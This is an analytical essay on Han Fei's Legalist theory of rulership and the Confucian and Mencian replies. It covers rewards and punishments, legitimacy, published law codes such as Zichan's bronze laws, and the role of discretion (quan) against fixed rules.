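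King Ling of Chu liked slim waists, and Han Fei reports that his state filled up with half-starved people (chapter 7). Duke Huan of Qi (reigned 685–643 BCE) enjoyed unusual food, so a courtier called Yiya steamed his own son's head and served it to him. Shudiao castrated himself so that the duke would put him in charge of the harem. In old age the duke relied on both men. When he died, the court was so busy fighting that nobody buried him, and maggots eventually crawled out of the door of his room.

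Han Fei concludes that a ruler must not let anyone see what he likes or dislikes. Otherwise his ministers know what to pretend to be, and he can no longer tell the able ones from the rest. If he hides his preferences, they have nothing to imitate and will show themselves as they are.

Han Fei thought that ministers could exploit even a ruler's taste for virtue. King Kuai of Yan admired worthy men, so his minister Zizhi let it be known that he would refuse the throne if the king offered it. The king, who wanted to imitate the ancient sages, did offer it. Zizhi accepted in 316 BCE, and the state came close to ruin. Confucius had said that a ruler's virtue moves his people as wind bends grass. Han Fei agreed that people adapt to whatever the ruler favours, but he thought that they mostly change only their outward behaviour, and that the ruler can't see past it.

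A published standard is, in one way, like a ruler's taste that everybody knows. People who will starve themselves for a king's approval will also work on whatever the law rewards, and Qin's soldiers were suspected of bringing in civilian heads to claim rewards. *Fa* still has advantages over a taste, because the ruler can choose to reward something the state needs, and results are usually harder to fake than manners. But a ruler who hides his tastes and writes down his rules still can't stop people from shaping themselves to fit what he rewards.

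### People who want no reward

The two handles work only on people who want what the ruler can give or fear what he can do to them. Han Fei knew there were others, such as hermits who despised riches and rank, and he dismissed them as politically useless. In chapter 6 he refuses to call a man upright for looking down on salaries and giving up his post. As Goldin explains Han Fei's reasoning, a ruler who can't control a minister with rewards and punishments can't control him at all, so he should be most suspicious of ministers who claim to act on higher principles.

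Such men were more common than the example of the hermits suggests. In *Han Feizi on Reputation-Driven Disobedience*, Liu (2024) distinguishes two kinds of self-interest in the *Han Feizi*, the pursuit of profit and the pursuit of reputation, and argues that reputation gives an absolute ruler far more trouble because other people confer it. For example, men who avenged an insult to a brother broke the law, and their neighbours admired them for it.

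Han Fei also tells of a soldier from Lu, Confucius's home state, who went into battle three times and ran away each time. When Confucius asked him why, the soldier said his old father would have nobody to look after him. In the story Confucius thinks this filial and gets him promoted, after which the people of Lu see nothing wrong in surrendering or running away (chapter 49).

Liu compares this with duelling in Europe, which men took more than three hundred years to give up after states began to outlaw it as early as the fifteenth century. Montesquieu, the eighteenth-century French political thinker, thought commerce would soften the love of honour and punishment tended to inflame it. Other writers hoped governments could quietly steer honour towards useful ends. Liu argues that neither method suits a ruler who means to hold all authority himself. Han Fei's ruler has to confront public opinion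 openly and become the only source of good reputations, and Liu thinks even this barely works. Shang Yang had tried to do the same for soldiers with his ranks of merit.

A greedy official is therefore more useful to Han Fei's ruler than an incorruptible one, because the ruler can predict what the greedy man will do, while the incorruptible man may refuse an order. In chapter 6 Han Fei compares a good minister to a hand, which serves the head and must strike out when swords threaten the body. The good minister waits for orders with an empty mind and "does not question whether they are right or wrong". Yet in chapter 42, as Pines points out, Han Fei presents himself as ready to die for his principles, which would make him the kind of man his own system could not control.

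### A ruler with almost nothing to do

Han Fei's ruler may not choose men by his own impression of them, show pleasure or anger, give an opinion before his ministers have given theirs, or do their work for them. "Let the cock herald the dawn, let the cat catch rats," Han Fei writes in chapter 8. If everyone does what he is good at, the ruler does not need to do anything. Watson compares the ruler to the head of a large corporation who sits in the innermost office and "quietly initials things".

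In return, Han Fei offers the ruler glory he has not earned. Clever ministers supply the plans and able ones carry them out (chapter 5). The ruler takes the credit for successes and leaves the blame for failures to his ministers, so his name never suffers. He may be a fool and still be "the corrector of the wise". Pines reads this as a frank appeal to the ruler's vanity, meant to get him to accept a system that gives him very little to decide. This arrangement also means that the man with the final word can never be at fault.

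In a 1989 passage that Pines quotes, the historian of Chinese philosophy A. C. Graham wrote that under this system the ministers have all the ideas and do all the work, while the ruler checks performance against title and rewards or punishes accordingly. The ruler, Graham wrote, has no functions "which could not be performed by an elementary computer". He then asked whether it is the ministers who really rule.

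The remark is fair to chapters 5, 7 and 8. If a promise and a result are both clear, comparing them takes no wisdom. An elementary computer could do it, and would have no personal tastes for anyone to discover. But the ruler has other, harder duties that such a computer could not perform. He has to change the laws when circumstances change, notice when ministers are forming a clique and break it up, and look into what a man actually achieved when his title is unclear. Above all, he has to know whether the reports he compares are true.

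### Despot, captive or figurehead

Scholars disagree about what sort of government this is. The historian Hsiao Kung-chuan, writing in the 1940s, considered it despotism, in which the ruler himself became the purpose of politics and its only standard. Many Chinese writers since have agreed. Ren, in *Han Fei and the Theoretical Gestalt of Operationalized Politics*, quotes the critic Wang Yuanhua, who thought Han Fei's law was the ruler's law and completely opposed to the people.

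Ren, a political scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, replies that it makes little sense to blame a man of the third century BCE for not being a democrat. He suggests asking instead what Han Fei thought would make a state work, and believes that Han Fei wanted power concentrated in the monarch but not abused. (Ren's translator, David Ownby, admits that he can't say exactly what Ren thinks of Han Fei.)

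Good evidence supports the despotic reading. The ruler holds both handles and makes the law, and no one can overrule him. Goldin adds that *gong*, often translated as "public interest", means in practice the interest of the ruler. But Hsiao himself noticed that only a man of rare talent could see through every plot without ever betraying a preference, and very few emperors in two thousand years came close. Yet Han Fei says in chapter 40 that he was planning for average rulers.

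Pines therefore separates the ruler as an institution from the ruler as a man. The institution must be all-powerful, because Han Fei believed that nothing else could hold a selfish society together. The man who occupies it is probably mediocre, so the system that keeps him supreme also keeps him from acting on his own ideas. Of the competing readings, this one fits the most chapters, including those that flatter the ruler. Liu lists several recent scholars who go further and call the scheme "constitutional", since it restrains wilful monarchs as well as disloyal ministers. That word overstates the restraint, because nobody in the scheme can make the ruler obey.

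Chapter 14 of the book also supports Graham's suggestion that the ministers really rule. After the usual warnings about treacherous ministers, Han Fei urges the ruler to find a man who possesses technique, such as Shang Yang, raise him to high office and let him order the state. Pines thinks this may be a late change of mind, though he concedes that nobody can prove the order in which Han Fei wrote the chapters.

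Goldin argues that Han Fei said different things to different audiences. Most of his chapters address kings, but in chapter 12 he teaches ministers to flatter a king, excuse his failures and steer his plans, which is the behaviour he tells kings to punish.

If Pines is right about chapter 14, the system needs at least one good man, an expert who understands the techniques and won't use them for himself. Han Fei never explains how such a man escapes the selfishness he finds in everyone else, or how an ordinary ruler would recognise him. Han Fei's own case suggests how hard that is. The king of Qin admired his essays and was delighted to receive him when he arrived as an envoy from Hán. Li Si, a minister of Qin who by tradition had studied under Xunzi with Han Fei, warned the king that a prince of Hán would always side with Hán. The king handed Han Fei over to his law officials, and Li Si sent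 poison to the prison before the king could regret it. Watson thinks nobody will ever know whether Li Si was worried for the state or merely jealous.

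## Why did Confucians hold that punishment and reward cost a ruler his legitimacy?

Han Fei wanted a government that would work even if nobody in it was good. Confucians doubted that such a government would work. They also thought that even if it did, the ruler would lose legitimacy, because people would obey him without accepting him and he would have done nothing to deserve their acceptance.

Confucius and Mencius accepted some punishment and reward, but opposed rulers who used them as substitutes for setting a good example, teaching the people and ensuring them a decent living. In the *Analects*, Confucius complains that punishments go wrong when ritual and music decay (13.3), which implies that they can also go right. He tells a disciple working as a steward to pardon minor offences (13.2), which suggests that serious ones could be punished.

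Some of the Confucians' reasons were predictions about how people would behave, so evidence could show them wrong. Others concerned what a ruler owes his people, and a Legalist could not answer those by pointing out that everyone obeys.

### Shame and evasion

The best-known Confucian argument on the subject is *Analects* 2.3. In Eno's translation, *The Analects of Confucius* (2015), if a ruler guides the people with policies and aligns them with punishments, the people "will evade them and have no shame". If he guides them with virtue (*de*) and aligns them with ritual (*li*), they will have a sense of shame and "fulfill their roles".

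The meaning of the passage's last word, *ge*, is unclear. James Legge, the nineteenth-century translator, took it to mean that people "become good". *《论语》(一)中·英对照版*, a Chinese-English edition that prints Legge's version, explains *ge* as "correct" and rejects several other readings, including "come", "reform" and "be respectful". Confucius is promising that people will come over to the ruler if the word means "come", or that they will correct themselves, presumably even when nobody is looking, if it means "correct". Self-correction is the bigger challenge to Legalism, because a ruler whose people corrected themselves would need far fewer inspectors and informers.

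Confucius doesn't explain why punishment should have this effect, but the reasoning is easy to supply. A penalty gives a man a reason not to get caught, so when he is tempted he works out how likely that is and how severe the punishment would be. A man who has learned through ritual to treat other people with respect asks himself whether he could bear to have done it. The two men may behave identically in front of a magistrate, but they differ when they are alone or when the law doesn't cover what they want to do.

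Shang Yang made people liable for one another's crimes, so they were hardly ever unwatched. Sima Qian reports that the people of Qin became law-abiding, which suggests that this worked, at least for a time. But their obedience is weak evidence that they felt shame, because people under constant watch have few chances to show whether they would be honest without it.

Han Fei would have agreed that people try to evade punishments, since much of his book is about catching people who do. The claim that punishment leaves people without shame is stronger. It may mean only that punishment fails to teach shame, or that it destroys shame people already have. A government could test this by introducing a penalty where people had behaved decently without one, then removing it and seeing whether they behaved decently again. The *Analects* offers no such evidence. It also compares government by punishment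 alone with government by virtue alone, which leaves open what happens when a ruler uses both.

A Legalist could also object that people's sense of shame may not support the law. The Lord of She boasted to Confucius about an upright man in his district who had testified against his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replied that in his own district fathers and sons covered up for each other, and that uprightness lay in doing so (13.18). A son who had learned that lesson would be ashamed to help the magistrate. Han Fei similarly complained that men who avenged their brothers were admired by their neighbours. Confucius was probably right that shame is a powerful motive, but people learn what to be ashamed of from their families and neighbours, and a ruler can't count on them to agree with him.

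### The bronze laws of Zheng and the iron laws of Jin

An older dispute gives a fuller account of how written penalties might teach evasion. In 536 BCE Zichan, the chief minister of the small state of Zheng, had its penal laws cast in bronze. Shuxiang, a minister in the larger state of Jin, wrote to Zichan that he had once had hopes for him but had now given them up. The exchange appears in the *Zuozhuan*, a history of the years 722–463 BCE, and Caldwell (2014) translates it in full in *Social Change and Written Law in Early Chinese Legal Thought*.

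According to Shuxiang, the ancient kings deliberated on each case and did not draw up penal codes, because they feared that codes would make people quarrelsome. They taught loyalty, rewarded good conduct, and looked for wise superiors and honest officials. Shuxiang warned that once people knew what the law said, they would stop being wary of their superiors, abandon ritual, and argue from the text over the smallest details. Lawsuits and bribes would multiply. He added that each of the three ancient dynasties had produced its penal code in its decline, and he wondered whether Zheng would outlast Zichan's generation.

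Zichan didn't dispute any of this in his reply. He said that he lacked the talent to provide for later generations and added, "I have done it to save this generation."

Shuxiang's letter makes the argument of *Analects* 2.3 in more detail, though he was not a follower of Confucius, who was only about fifteen at the time. When a ruler publishes an exact list of offences, a man who wants to do something shabby can check whether his scheme is on it, and he stops asking how a decent person would behave. A company looking for gaps in a tax code does much the same. The claim that published laws have this effect is testable, although the result would depend on how good the code was and how honest people had been without it.

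Shuxiang's letter also makes the less attractive argument that public laws would make commoners stop being wary of the nobles who judged them. Caldwell points out that such laws would force those judges to defend their verdicts to anyone who could read. The nobles would lose only the authority to give judgements that nobody could check. The kings Shuxiang describes also used ranks, salaries and "strict punishments", so he accepted that governments use force. He objected to letting people know the penalties in advance.

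In 513 BCE, twenty-three years after the letter, Shuxiang's own state of Jin also put a book of punishments on cauldrons, using iron contributed by two of its leading ministers, Zhao Yang and Xun Yin. The *Zuozhuan* has Confucius condemn the ministers. The people will now attend only to the cauldrons, he says, and he asks, "How will they revere the noble?" He thinks there can be no state without a distinction between noble and base. His complaint is about rank and has little to do with whether the laws were harsh or the people had any shame.

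It is doubtful that Confucius said this. Many scholars think editors compiled the *Zuozhuan* in the middle or late Warring States period, and estimates of the date of its speeches range from the fifth century BCE to the first century CE. The criticism also seems to confuse two ministers with the same honorific name, since it traces the laws to a military review held under the other minister more than a century earlier. Caldwell cites the historians David Schaberg and Wai-yee Li, who think the compilers linked written codes with declining dynasties to argue for rule by virtuous men. If so, the story of Shuxiang and Zichan may partly reflect a later quarrel with people like Shang Yang.

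Other passages in the same history accept written law. In 501 BCE a minister in Zheng killed Deng Xi but went on using the *Bamboo Book of Punishments* that Deng Xi had written. The commentator in the *Zuozhuan* criticizes the minister for killing a man who was useful to the state but does not object to the book. Nine years later, a fire broke out near the duke's palace in Lu, Confucius's home state. The minister Ji Huanzi ordered people to save the structure on which the state displayed its laws, saying, "Old statutes cannot be lost." Even in the *Analects*, Confucius calls Zichan generous (14.9).

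Confucians therefore had no settled objection to publishing laws. Their more lasting worry was that a ruler might rely on laws and neglect everything that Shuxiang's kings had done first. Zichan seems to have shared this worry. Some four centuries later Sima Tan, who coined the term *fajia*, judged the Legalists' approach in much the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he called it "a one-time policy that could not be constantly applied".

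### Punishing people whom nobody has taught

When the disciple Zizhang asked Confucius what qualifies a man to take part in government, Confucius told him, among other things, to avoid four evils (*Analects* 20.2). "To execute people without having given them instruction is called cruelty," Confucius says. He calls it oppression to inspect people's work without warning them, and theft to give orders late and still insist on the deadline. The last evil is to be stingy in handing out what people are due, which he calls behaving like a clerk.

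The passage comes from the last book of the *Analects*, which Eno regards as a late appendix, so its author may have known about Legalist government. Its argument is moral, since Confucius would call an unannounced inspection oppressive even though it may well make people work harder.

Legalists could meet part of this standard more easily than Shuxiang's kings, who published no code and so gave people much less warning. The Legalists wanted every commoner to know the laws, so that nobody would suffer for breaking a rule he had never heard of. Han Fei's treatment of officials is harder to defend, because an official who misread one of the ruler's deliberately confusing edicts had received no fair warning.

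However, Confucius asked for "instruction", which gives a man the chance to become someone who wouldn't steal, while a warning only lets him know what will happen if he does. Confucius applied the same idea to war, saying that a ruler who does not teach his people to fight is throwing them away (13.30). His pupil Zengzi applied it to criminal justice. When one of the great families of Lu appointed a man as warden, Zengzi told him that the rulers had lost the right way and had long left the people to themselves. If the warden established the facts of a crime, he should feel pity and take no pleasure in it, though Zengzi did not tell him to let the criminal go (19.19).

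A ruler owes people moral teaching only if it can do them good. Legalists thought people would always be selfish, so they saw no point in teaching them to be better. On that view, a clear warning is all a ruler can fairly give. Xunzi had an equally low opinion of untrained people but thought training worked. The moral argument therefore depends on the factual question of how far education can change people.

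Mencius's argument depends less on education. He tells King Xuan of Qi (*Mencius* 1A7) that only an exceptional man can keep a steady heart without a steady livelihood. Ordinary people without a steady livelihood will go astray and stop at nothing. A ruler who lets them sink into crime and then punishes them has set a trap for them, which no humane man in authority would do.

Mencius then tells the king how to avoid trapping his people. Each household should plant mulberry trees on a plot of five *mu*, so that people over fifty can wear silk. If families breed their chickens, pigs and dogs at the right times, people over seventy can eat meat. If the state doesn't call men away from a field of a hundred *mu* in the growing season, a family of eight need not go hungry. Village schools come after that, because Mencius thought that people who used all their strength to stay alive had no time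 for ritual and right conduct.

Mencius agrees with the Legalists that most people respond to their circumstances and that the ruler should arrange those circumstances. But he thinks the ruler should give people a secure living before asking for good conduct, whereas Shang Yang's followers closed off other ways of making a living so that people would have to farm and fight. Mencius would presumably have seen this as a trap, even though Qin's laws were all public, because the state made other ways of living hard and then punished people for turning to them.

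Han Fei could reply that goods were scarce because the population had grown, which was no ruler's fault. That would weaken Mencius's charge in a year of famine, but it would not excuse a ruler who made people poor on purpose. Mencius's argument also does not protect every offender, since many crimes have nothing to do with hunger.

### Submission in the heart

Mencius (Meng Tzu) also distinguishes two ways of winning power (*Mencius* 2A3). A man who uses force and pretends to be benevolent needs a large state to become leader of the other princes, but a man who practises benevolence through virtue can become a true king with a small one. King Tang, the founder of the Shang dynasty, began with only seventy *li* (about 30 kilometres) of territory, and King Wen of Zhou with a hundred. People whom a ruler subdues by force "do not submit to him in heart", Mencius says, but submit only because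 they are too weak to resist. People whom he wins by virtue submit gladly, as the seventy disciples did to Confucius.

Mencius is partly predicting that a conquered people will turn on its ruler as soon as he weakens, while a people that accepts its ruler will stand by him. Historians can look for cases, and the Han writer Jia Yi later made the sudden collapse of Qin the most famous one. Mencius is also making a point about what acceptance means, since a man who obeys because he can't resist has not accepted his ruler, however long he obeys.

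Mencius 2A3 is about force, and rewards are a harder case. Nobody compels a man who farms or fights for a reward he wants, and he may be pleased with the ruler who rewards him. *Mencius* 7A14 comes nearer to this problem. In the translation by Brooks and Brooks, two scholars of early China, good government "wins the wealth of the people" while good teaching "wins their hearts". People fear the man who practises good government and love the man who teaches them well. "Good government" here seems to mean something like efficient administration. Elsewhere the book uses the same phrase as praise, one reason Brooks and Brooks doubt that a single author wrote it all.

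Xunzi discussed rewards in a debate about war before the king of Zhao (*Xunzi*, chapter 15). He said that the state of Qi paid its soldiers for each head they took, which was almost the same as hiring day labourers in the market and sending them to fight. Such men would do against a small, weak enemy, but would scatter like birds before a strong one. He thought that people who act for a reward stop when they see that they may get hurt. He ranked Qin's soldiers above Qi's and admitted that Qin had been winning for four generations by method and not by luck, but he still thought that its soldiers were selling their labour. This admission weakens his argument, since Qin's soldiers evidently did not stop when they saw danger. Qin kept them fighting by punishing the squads of men who fled and promoting the sons of men who died.

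Later military writers adopted the idea that a ruler should win people's hearts. Chiu (2024), in *Seven Military Classics*, studies seven handbooks that became the standard texts for military education in the eleventh century CE. They mix Confucian, Legalist and other ideas. One of them, the *Three Strategies of Huang Shigong*, says that men submit with their bodies to the government of a worthy man and with their minds to that of a sage. Chiu finds two reasons in the handbooks why a well-governed state should win its wars. Its people are more willing to make sacrifices for it, and it suffers less from corruption, so it can use its men and supplies better. Shang Yang could have accepted the point about corruption without caring about people's hearts.

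Chiu also cites modern research by Reiter and Stam, which found that soldiers of autocratic states have been more likely to surrender to democratic opponents, from whom they expected better treatment. In the Second World War, German soldiers surrendered more readily to American and British troops than to Soviet ones. This supports the handbooks' advice to treat enemies well. It is weaker support for Mencius, because a soldier who chooses the kinder captor is still calculating what is best for himself, as a Legalist would expect.

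### The ruler who needs no killing

In three consecutive passages of the *Analects*, Confucius answers Ji Kangzi, the head of the most powerful family in Lu. When Ji Kangzi asks about government, Confucius plays on the similar-sounding words for "govern" and "upright": "If you lead with uprightness, who will dare not to be upright?" (12.17). When Ji Kangzi worries about bandits, Confucius says that if he were not greedy himself, people would not steal even if he paid them to (12.18). Ji Kangzi then suggests killing people who have lost the right way in order to hurry the others towards it. Confucius asks why he needs to kill anyone, says the people will be good if he wants what is good, and compares the ruler's virtue to wind that bends the grass (12.19).

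This is a very strong prediction, and there is little evidence for it. Confucius looked for a ruler who would let him try it and never found one. He is more cautious elsewhere, agreeing with a proverb that if good men governed for a hundred years, they could do away with cruelty and killing (13.11). No ruler reigns that long, so most would have to go on punishing people in the meantime. Han Fei's story of the king who liked slim waists counts against the stronger version, because people slimmed to please him without changing their characters.

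Eno notes that *junzi*, the word in *Analects* 12.19 for the person whose virtue resembles the wind, can mean either a man of high moral character or simply a man in power. If it means a man in power, the saying is also a warning that people will copy a bad ruler's vices, and Han Fei would have agreed with much of it.

Confucius's answers also contain a moral argument that depends on who was asking. The Ji family had pushed aside the legitimate dukes of Lu, and Eno compares families like theirs to the Mafia because they kept control of their regions by threatening force. Ji Kangzi wanted to punish thieves when his own family had taken a state, so he was in a poor position to condemn them, whether or not a better example would have stopped them. This is an inference from the setting, since Confucius doesn't accuse him of usurpation here, but the phrase "if you yourself were truly not covetous"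 is pointed enough to support it.

For the same reason, a Confucian ruler must let people see him. The *Analects* compares him to the pole star, which "keeps its place and all the stars turn towards it" (2.1, Chinese Text Project, *Wei Zheng*). Han Fei's ruler also sits still, but he hides his feelings and leaves the blame for failures to his ministers. Confucius's disciple Zigong said that a good man's mistakes are like eclipses, because everybody sees them and looks up to him when he corrects them (19.21). A ruler who can never be at fault cannot earn respect this way.

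Han Fei planned for average rulers, so he would have asked where a virtuous one was to come from. Mencius thought he could start with King Xuan of Qi, who was not a sage. The king had once seen a frightened ox being led to slaughter so that its blood could consecrate a new bell. He couldn't bear it and told his officials to use a sheep instead (1A7). His people thought he was saving money, but Mencius told him that he had acted from compassion, because he had seen the ox and not the sheep. Mencius argued that a king who could be kind to an ox could also be kind to his people, and that one who wasn't was unwilling rather than unable.

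The story makes it plausible that an ordinary ruler has some compassion to build on. It also shows how unreliable that compassion is, since the sheep died only because the ruler hadn't seen it.

### If everyone obeyed

Shang Yang's followers promised that heavy penalties would in time leave the state with nobody to punish. If they were right and everyone obeyed every law, nobody would look for gaps in the code, Ji Kangzi would have no bandits, and Xunzi's hired soldiers would never run away. The Confucian predictions of disorder would all have failed.

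If everyone obeyed the law, the state would not execute people it had not taught, because it would not execute anyone. But it would still be threatening people it had not taught, and Mencius's complaint about their livelihood would still stand, because people can go hungry without breaking a law. Ji Kangzi would be no more upright than before. Perfect obedience would not show that people accepted their ruler, since people who were too weak or too closely watched to resist would probably obey too.

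A Legalist might reasonably ask why a ruler who is already obeyed should also want acceptance. The Confucians' practical answer was that he will need it when his strength fails. When Zigong asked what a state needs, Confucius named food, weapons and the people's faith in their ruler (12.7). If forced to choose, he would give up the weapons first and then the food, because "if the people do not have faith, the state cannot stand." This is still a prediction about survival, so it would not apply to a ruler whose strength never failed.

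Their other answer concerned a ruler's right to his position. Mencius says that the sage king Yao put Shun in charge of the nation's affairs, and that the people showed their acceptance of Shun by being at peace under him (5A5). Heaven gave the throne, but it saw as the people saw. Daily Philosophy's *Confucianism and Just War* overstates the Confucian principle when it says that rulers are legitimate only while they govern humanely and without coercion. Confucians approved of expeditions to punish tyrants, and King Wu of Zhou, one of their model kings, won his throne in battle. They allowed a ruler to use force against wrongdoers, but they did not think his claim on everyone else could rest on force alone.

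The number of people who accept their ruler is a matter of fact, though it is hard to find out in a state where answering honestly is dangerous. A low crime rate can't settle whether a ruler needs that acceptance to have a right to rule, because that is a moral question.

### Han Fei's answer about Duke Ai

In chapter 49 of the *Han Feizi*, Han Fei argues that people naturally yield to authority and that few of them can be moved by righteousness. His example is Confucius, a sage who travelled everywhere, perfecting his conduct and teaching the right way, yet found only seventy men who admired him enough to serve him. Duke Ai of Lu (reigned 494–468 BCE) was a mediocre ruler, but nobody in his state dared to disobey him, and Confucius became his subject. Han Fei concludes that Confucius yielded to the duke's position (*shi*), because he would not have submitted if righteousness had decided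 the matter.

Mencius had used these same seventy disciples as his example of willing submission, whereas Han Fei cared about how few they were. Both points can be true. Han Fei has the stronger argument about how to get a whole population to pay its taxes, because a state has to govern everyone in it. But he hasn't shown that Duke Ai's subjects submitted willingly, only that a ruler can do without willing submission for as long as he holds his position.

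Duke Ai is also a poor example of a ruler who kept his authority. In the *Analects* he asks Confucius what he should do to make the people obey (2.19), which suggests that some of them dared to disobey him. He asks a disciple what to do in a famine year, because his revenue doesn't cover his expenses (12.9). Three great families, including Ji Kangzi's, held the real power in Lu.

In 481 BCE Chen Heng, a minister in the neighbouring state of Qi, murdered his duke. Han Fei calls him Tian Chang and uses him as a warning about ministers who win people over with gifts. Confucius bathed, as he would have before a solemn ritual, went to court and asked Duke Ai to punish the murderer (14.21). The duke told him to report it to the heads of the three families. Confucius did so, and they refused.

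Han Fei could say that Duke Ai was weak because he had let go of the two handles, punishment and reward, and he would have a point. But Confucius did not serve the duke out of deference to power, since the duke had very little. In the *Analects*, Confucius says he reported the murder because a man of his rank had a duty to do so. Ritual required him to treat the duke as his ruler, even though the duke could neither compel nor impress him.

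## Can rules govern without people of good judgement?

Even if the Confucians dropped their argument about legitimacy and agreed that a ruler needs only obedience, they could still object that he would govern badly by relying on rules alone. People have to carry out the rules and notice when following them would be foolish. Han Fei could not dismiss this objection as moralising, because it concerns whether the state works, which mattered most to him.

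### Tools that need a hand

Mencius argues from craftsmen's tools, much as Han Fei later did (*Mencius* 4A1). He says that even Li Lou, who had legendary eyesight, and Gongshu, a famous craftsman, could not have made a true square or circle without a set square and a compass. A great musician still needs pitch pipes to fix his notes. In the same way, the sage kings Yao and Shun could not have brought order to the world without benevolent government. Mencius complains that some princes of his own day have kind hearts and are famous for kindness, but their people get nothing from it. King Xuan of Qi, who spared the ox, sounds like one of them.

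Mencius then quotes a saying that goodness alone is not enough for government and that, in James Legge's translation in the Chinese Text Project's *Li Lou I*, "laws alone cannot carry themselves into practice". The word translated as "laws" is *fa*, though Mencius seems to be thinking mainly of the institutions that the ancient kings left behind. He says that nobody who followed these ever went wrong, but he wants only benevolent men in high office, because a bad man there spreads his wickedness to everyone below him.

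Xunzi explains in more detail than Mencius what happens to good laws in the hands of poor officials. At the start of his chapter 12, he writes that there are people who create order, but no *fa* that create it. (*The Role of Virtue in Xunzi’s 荀子 Political Philosophy* (Harris 2013) translates "people who create order" as "well-ordered people", which the phrase can also mean.) Archer Yi's methods survive, he writes, but not every generation has an Archer Yi to hit the target. Even sketchy *fa* are enough when a gentleman is in charge, but without one even complete *fa* fail, because officials apply them in the wrong order and can't respond when circumstances change. Xunzi adds that people who know the details of the *fa* but not the reasons for them will cause chaos, however much they have learned.

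Xunzi thought Shen Dao had made this mistake. In Stanford University's page of extracts, *Xúnzĭ 荀子*, he says Shen Dao was so blinded by *fa* that he did not understand worth, meaning the quality of particular people.

Xunzi concludes that a wise ruler hurries to find the right man, while a foolish one hurries to secure his own position (*shi*). The wise ruler works hard at the search, and afterwards he has almost as little to do as Han Fei's ruler. But Xunzi's ruler can rest because he trusts the man he has chosen.

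### The drowning sister-in-law

The debater Chunyu Kun once asked Mencius whether ritual forbids men and women to touch hands when they give or receive things (4A17). Mencius said it does. Chunyu Kun then asked whether a man should use his hand to rescue his drowning sister-in-law. Mencius answered that anyone who would not is a wolf. He explained that not touching is ritual, while pulling her out is *quan* (discretion).

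*Quan* originally meant the weight on a balance, and so "weighing". Confucians used it for judging when a case calls for departing from a rule. Mencius thinks a man must break the rule against touching his sister-in-law to save her from drowning. But he doesn't abolish the rule or call it mistaken, and he would presumably expect the man to keep it again the next day. Someone who had learned every rule of ritual but not that ritual exists to express concern for people might stay on the bank and think he had behaved well.

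A Legalist could reply that the remedy is a better rule, such as "do not touch your sister-in-law unless she is drowning". That rule would not cover a sister-in-law who is in a burning house or ill with a fever, and somebody would have to decide whether the fever was bad enough to justify touching her. The drafter could add "except in emergencies", but then the man who finds her would have to judge what counts as an emergency.

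Confucians knew that *quan* was risky. Confucius says that a man may be fit to study with, and even to take a firm stand with, and still not be fit to share in weighing (*Analects* 9.30). Chunyu Kun tested the limits of the idea by asking Mencius why he didn't reach out his hand when the whole world was drowning, presumably meaning that Mencius should bend his principles and get into office. Mencius replied that a hand will rescue a drowning woman, but only right principles will rescue the world. So high stakes alone do not justify breaking a rule. Mencius gives no test for telling the two kinds of case apart, and any test would be another rule that somebody had to apply sensibly.

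### The orchards of Qin

Han Fei understood that rules sometimes give bad results. He still has the keeper of the hat punished in his story, and in chapter 35 he tells a grimmer one. During a famine in Qin, a minister asked King Zhaoxiang to open the royal gardens, which had enough vegetables, acorns, jujubes and chestnuts to keep the people alive. The king refused, saying that Qin's law rewarded only merit and that free food would go to people who had not earned it as well as those who had. He thought it better to throw the fruit away and have order. In a second version, he says it is better to let people die and have order than to keep them alive in disorder.

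Han Fei tells this as an example of a king who understood his job. The king's reasoning depends on the prediction that people will stop working if the state feeds them whether they work or not. That worry is reasonable in an ordinary year but weak in a famine, because the harvest has failed for hard workers and idlers alike, and most people would not risk starving again just because the state had once given them acorns.

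A better argument is that exceptions multiply. A ruler who believes he understands the purpose behind a law will find more and more cases where that purpose seems to require breaking it. He may be right about the famine and wrong the next three times, and his ministers will soon learn which appeals move him. Han Fei could accept that *quan* is sometimes the best response and still think that a state that permits it does worse over a century than one that doesn't, though neither he nor Mencius had any way to measure this.

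### Why a correct decision can cause resentment

Shen Dao argued against discretion without assuming that the ruler decides badly. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that if a ruler sets aside *fa* and governs by himself, rewards and punishments come from his heart. A man who receives exactly the reward he deserves keeps hoping for more, because he knows the ruler could have given it. A man who is punished fairly keeps asking for leniency, because he knows the ruler could have granted it. And since no ruler's heart is perfectly steady, people with equal merits will sooner or later get different rewards, which Shen Dao says is the source of resentment. When *fa* determines rewards and punishments, each man takes his share and expects nothing from the ruler personally.

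Shen Dao uses the example of drawing lots to divide up horses to suggest that people will more willingly accept a ruler who doesn't use his judgement on them. This reverses the Confucian argument about legitimacy.

Shen Dao was right that people resent decisions that seem to depend on a ruler's moods. But drawing lots suits the division of horses because the men have equal claims and nobody needs to know anything about them. A judge who drew lots would cause plenty of resentment. A rigid rule can also cause it, and the king's consistency would hardly have consoled the families who watched the royal chestnuts rot. Shen Dao's argument is strongest against a ruler who gives no reasons. If a ruler explained his decisions and decided similar cases the same way, people would have much less reason to hope that his moods would favour them.

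### Straight arrows

Han Fei's other reply is that good judgement may be valuable, but a state cannot find enough of it. He argues this in three chapters and describes a different kind of shortage in each.

In chapter 49 of the Han Feizi, Han Fei argues that there are only ten honest men for hundreds of offices, so a ruler who insists on honesty will leave most of the posts empty. He advises the ruler to make his laws uniform and stop looking for wise men.

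Chapter 50 concerns the population at large. Han Fei says that a fletcher who waited for naturally straight shafts would not make an arrow in a hundred generations, and a wheelwright who waited for naturally round wood would not make a wheel in a thousand. People still ride in carriages and shoot birds because craftsmen bend and straighten ordinary wood. Han Fei adds that a good craftsman would not prize naturally straight or round wood, since more than one person wants to ride and an archer wants more than one shot. The ruler should likewise ignore the rare man who is good without rewards or punishments and, in Harris's translation, "use what works for the majority".

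Xunzi had already used the same comparison for education. He observed that once a craftsman has steamed a straight piece of wood and bent it into a wheel, it stays bent even after it dries in the sun. Han Fei thought people would return to their old behavior as soon as the ruler stopped constraining them. Much of the dispute depends on whether training changes people lastingly, and the comparison with wood can't settle that.

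In chapter 40, Han Fei says that very few hereditary kings are as good as Yao and Shun or as bad as the tyrants Jie and Zhou. He is concerned with the rulers in between, who will have order if they hold to the law and keep their position, and disorder if they give these up. He argues that a state that abandons law and waits for a Yao will have one generation of order for every thousand of disorder, while a state that keeps to law will fall into disorder only under a Jie, for one generation in a thousand. *A mediocre ruler must rule* (2025), an article on Han Fei's theory of rulership, starts from his remark that most rulers have little talent and argues that his analogies portray the ruler as a paranoid man.

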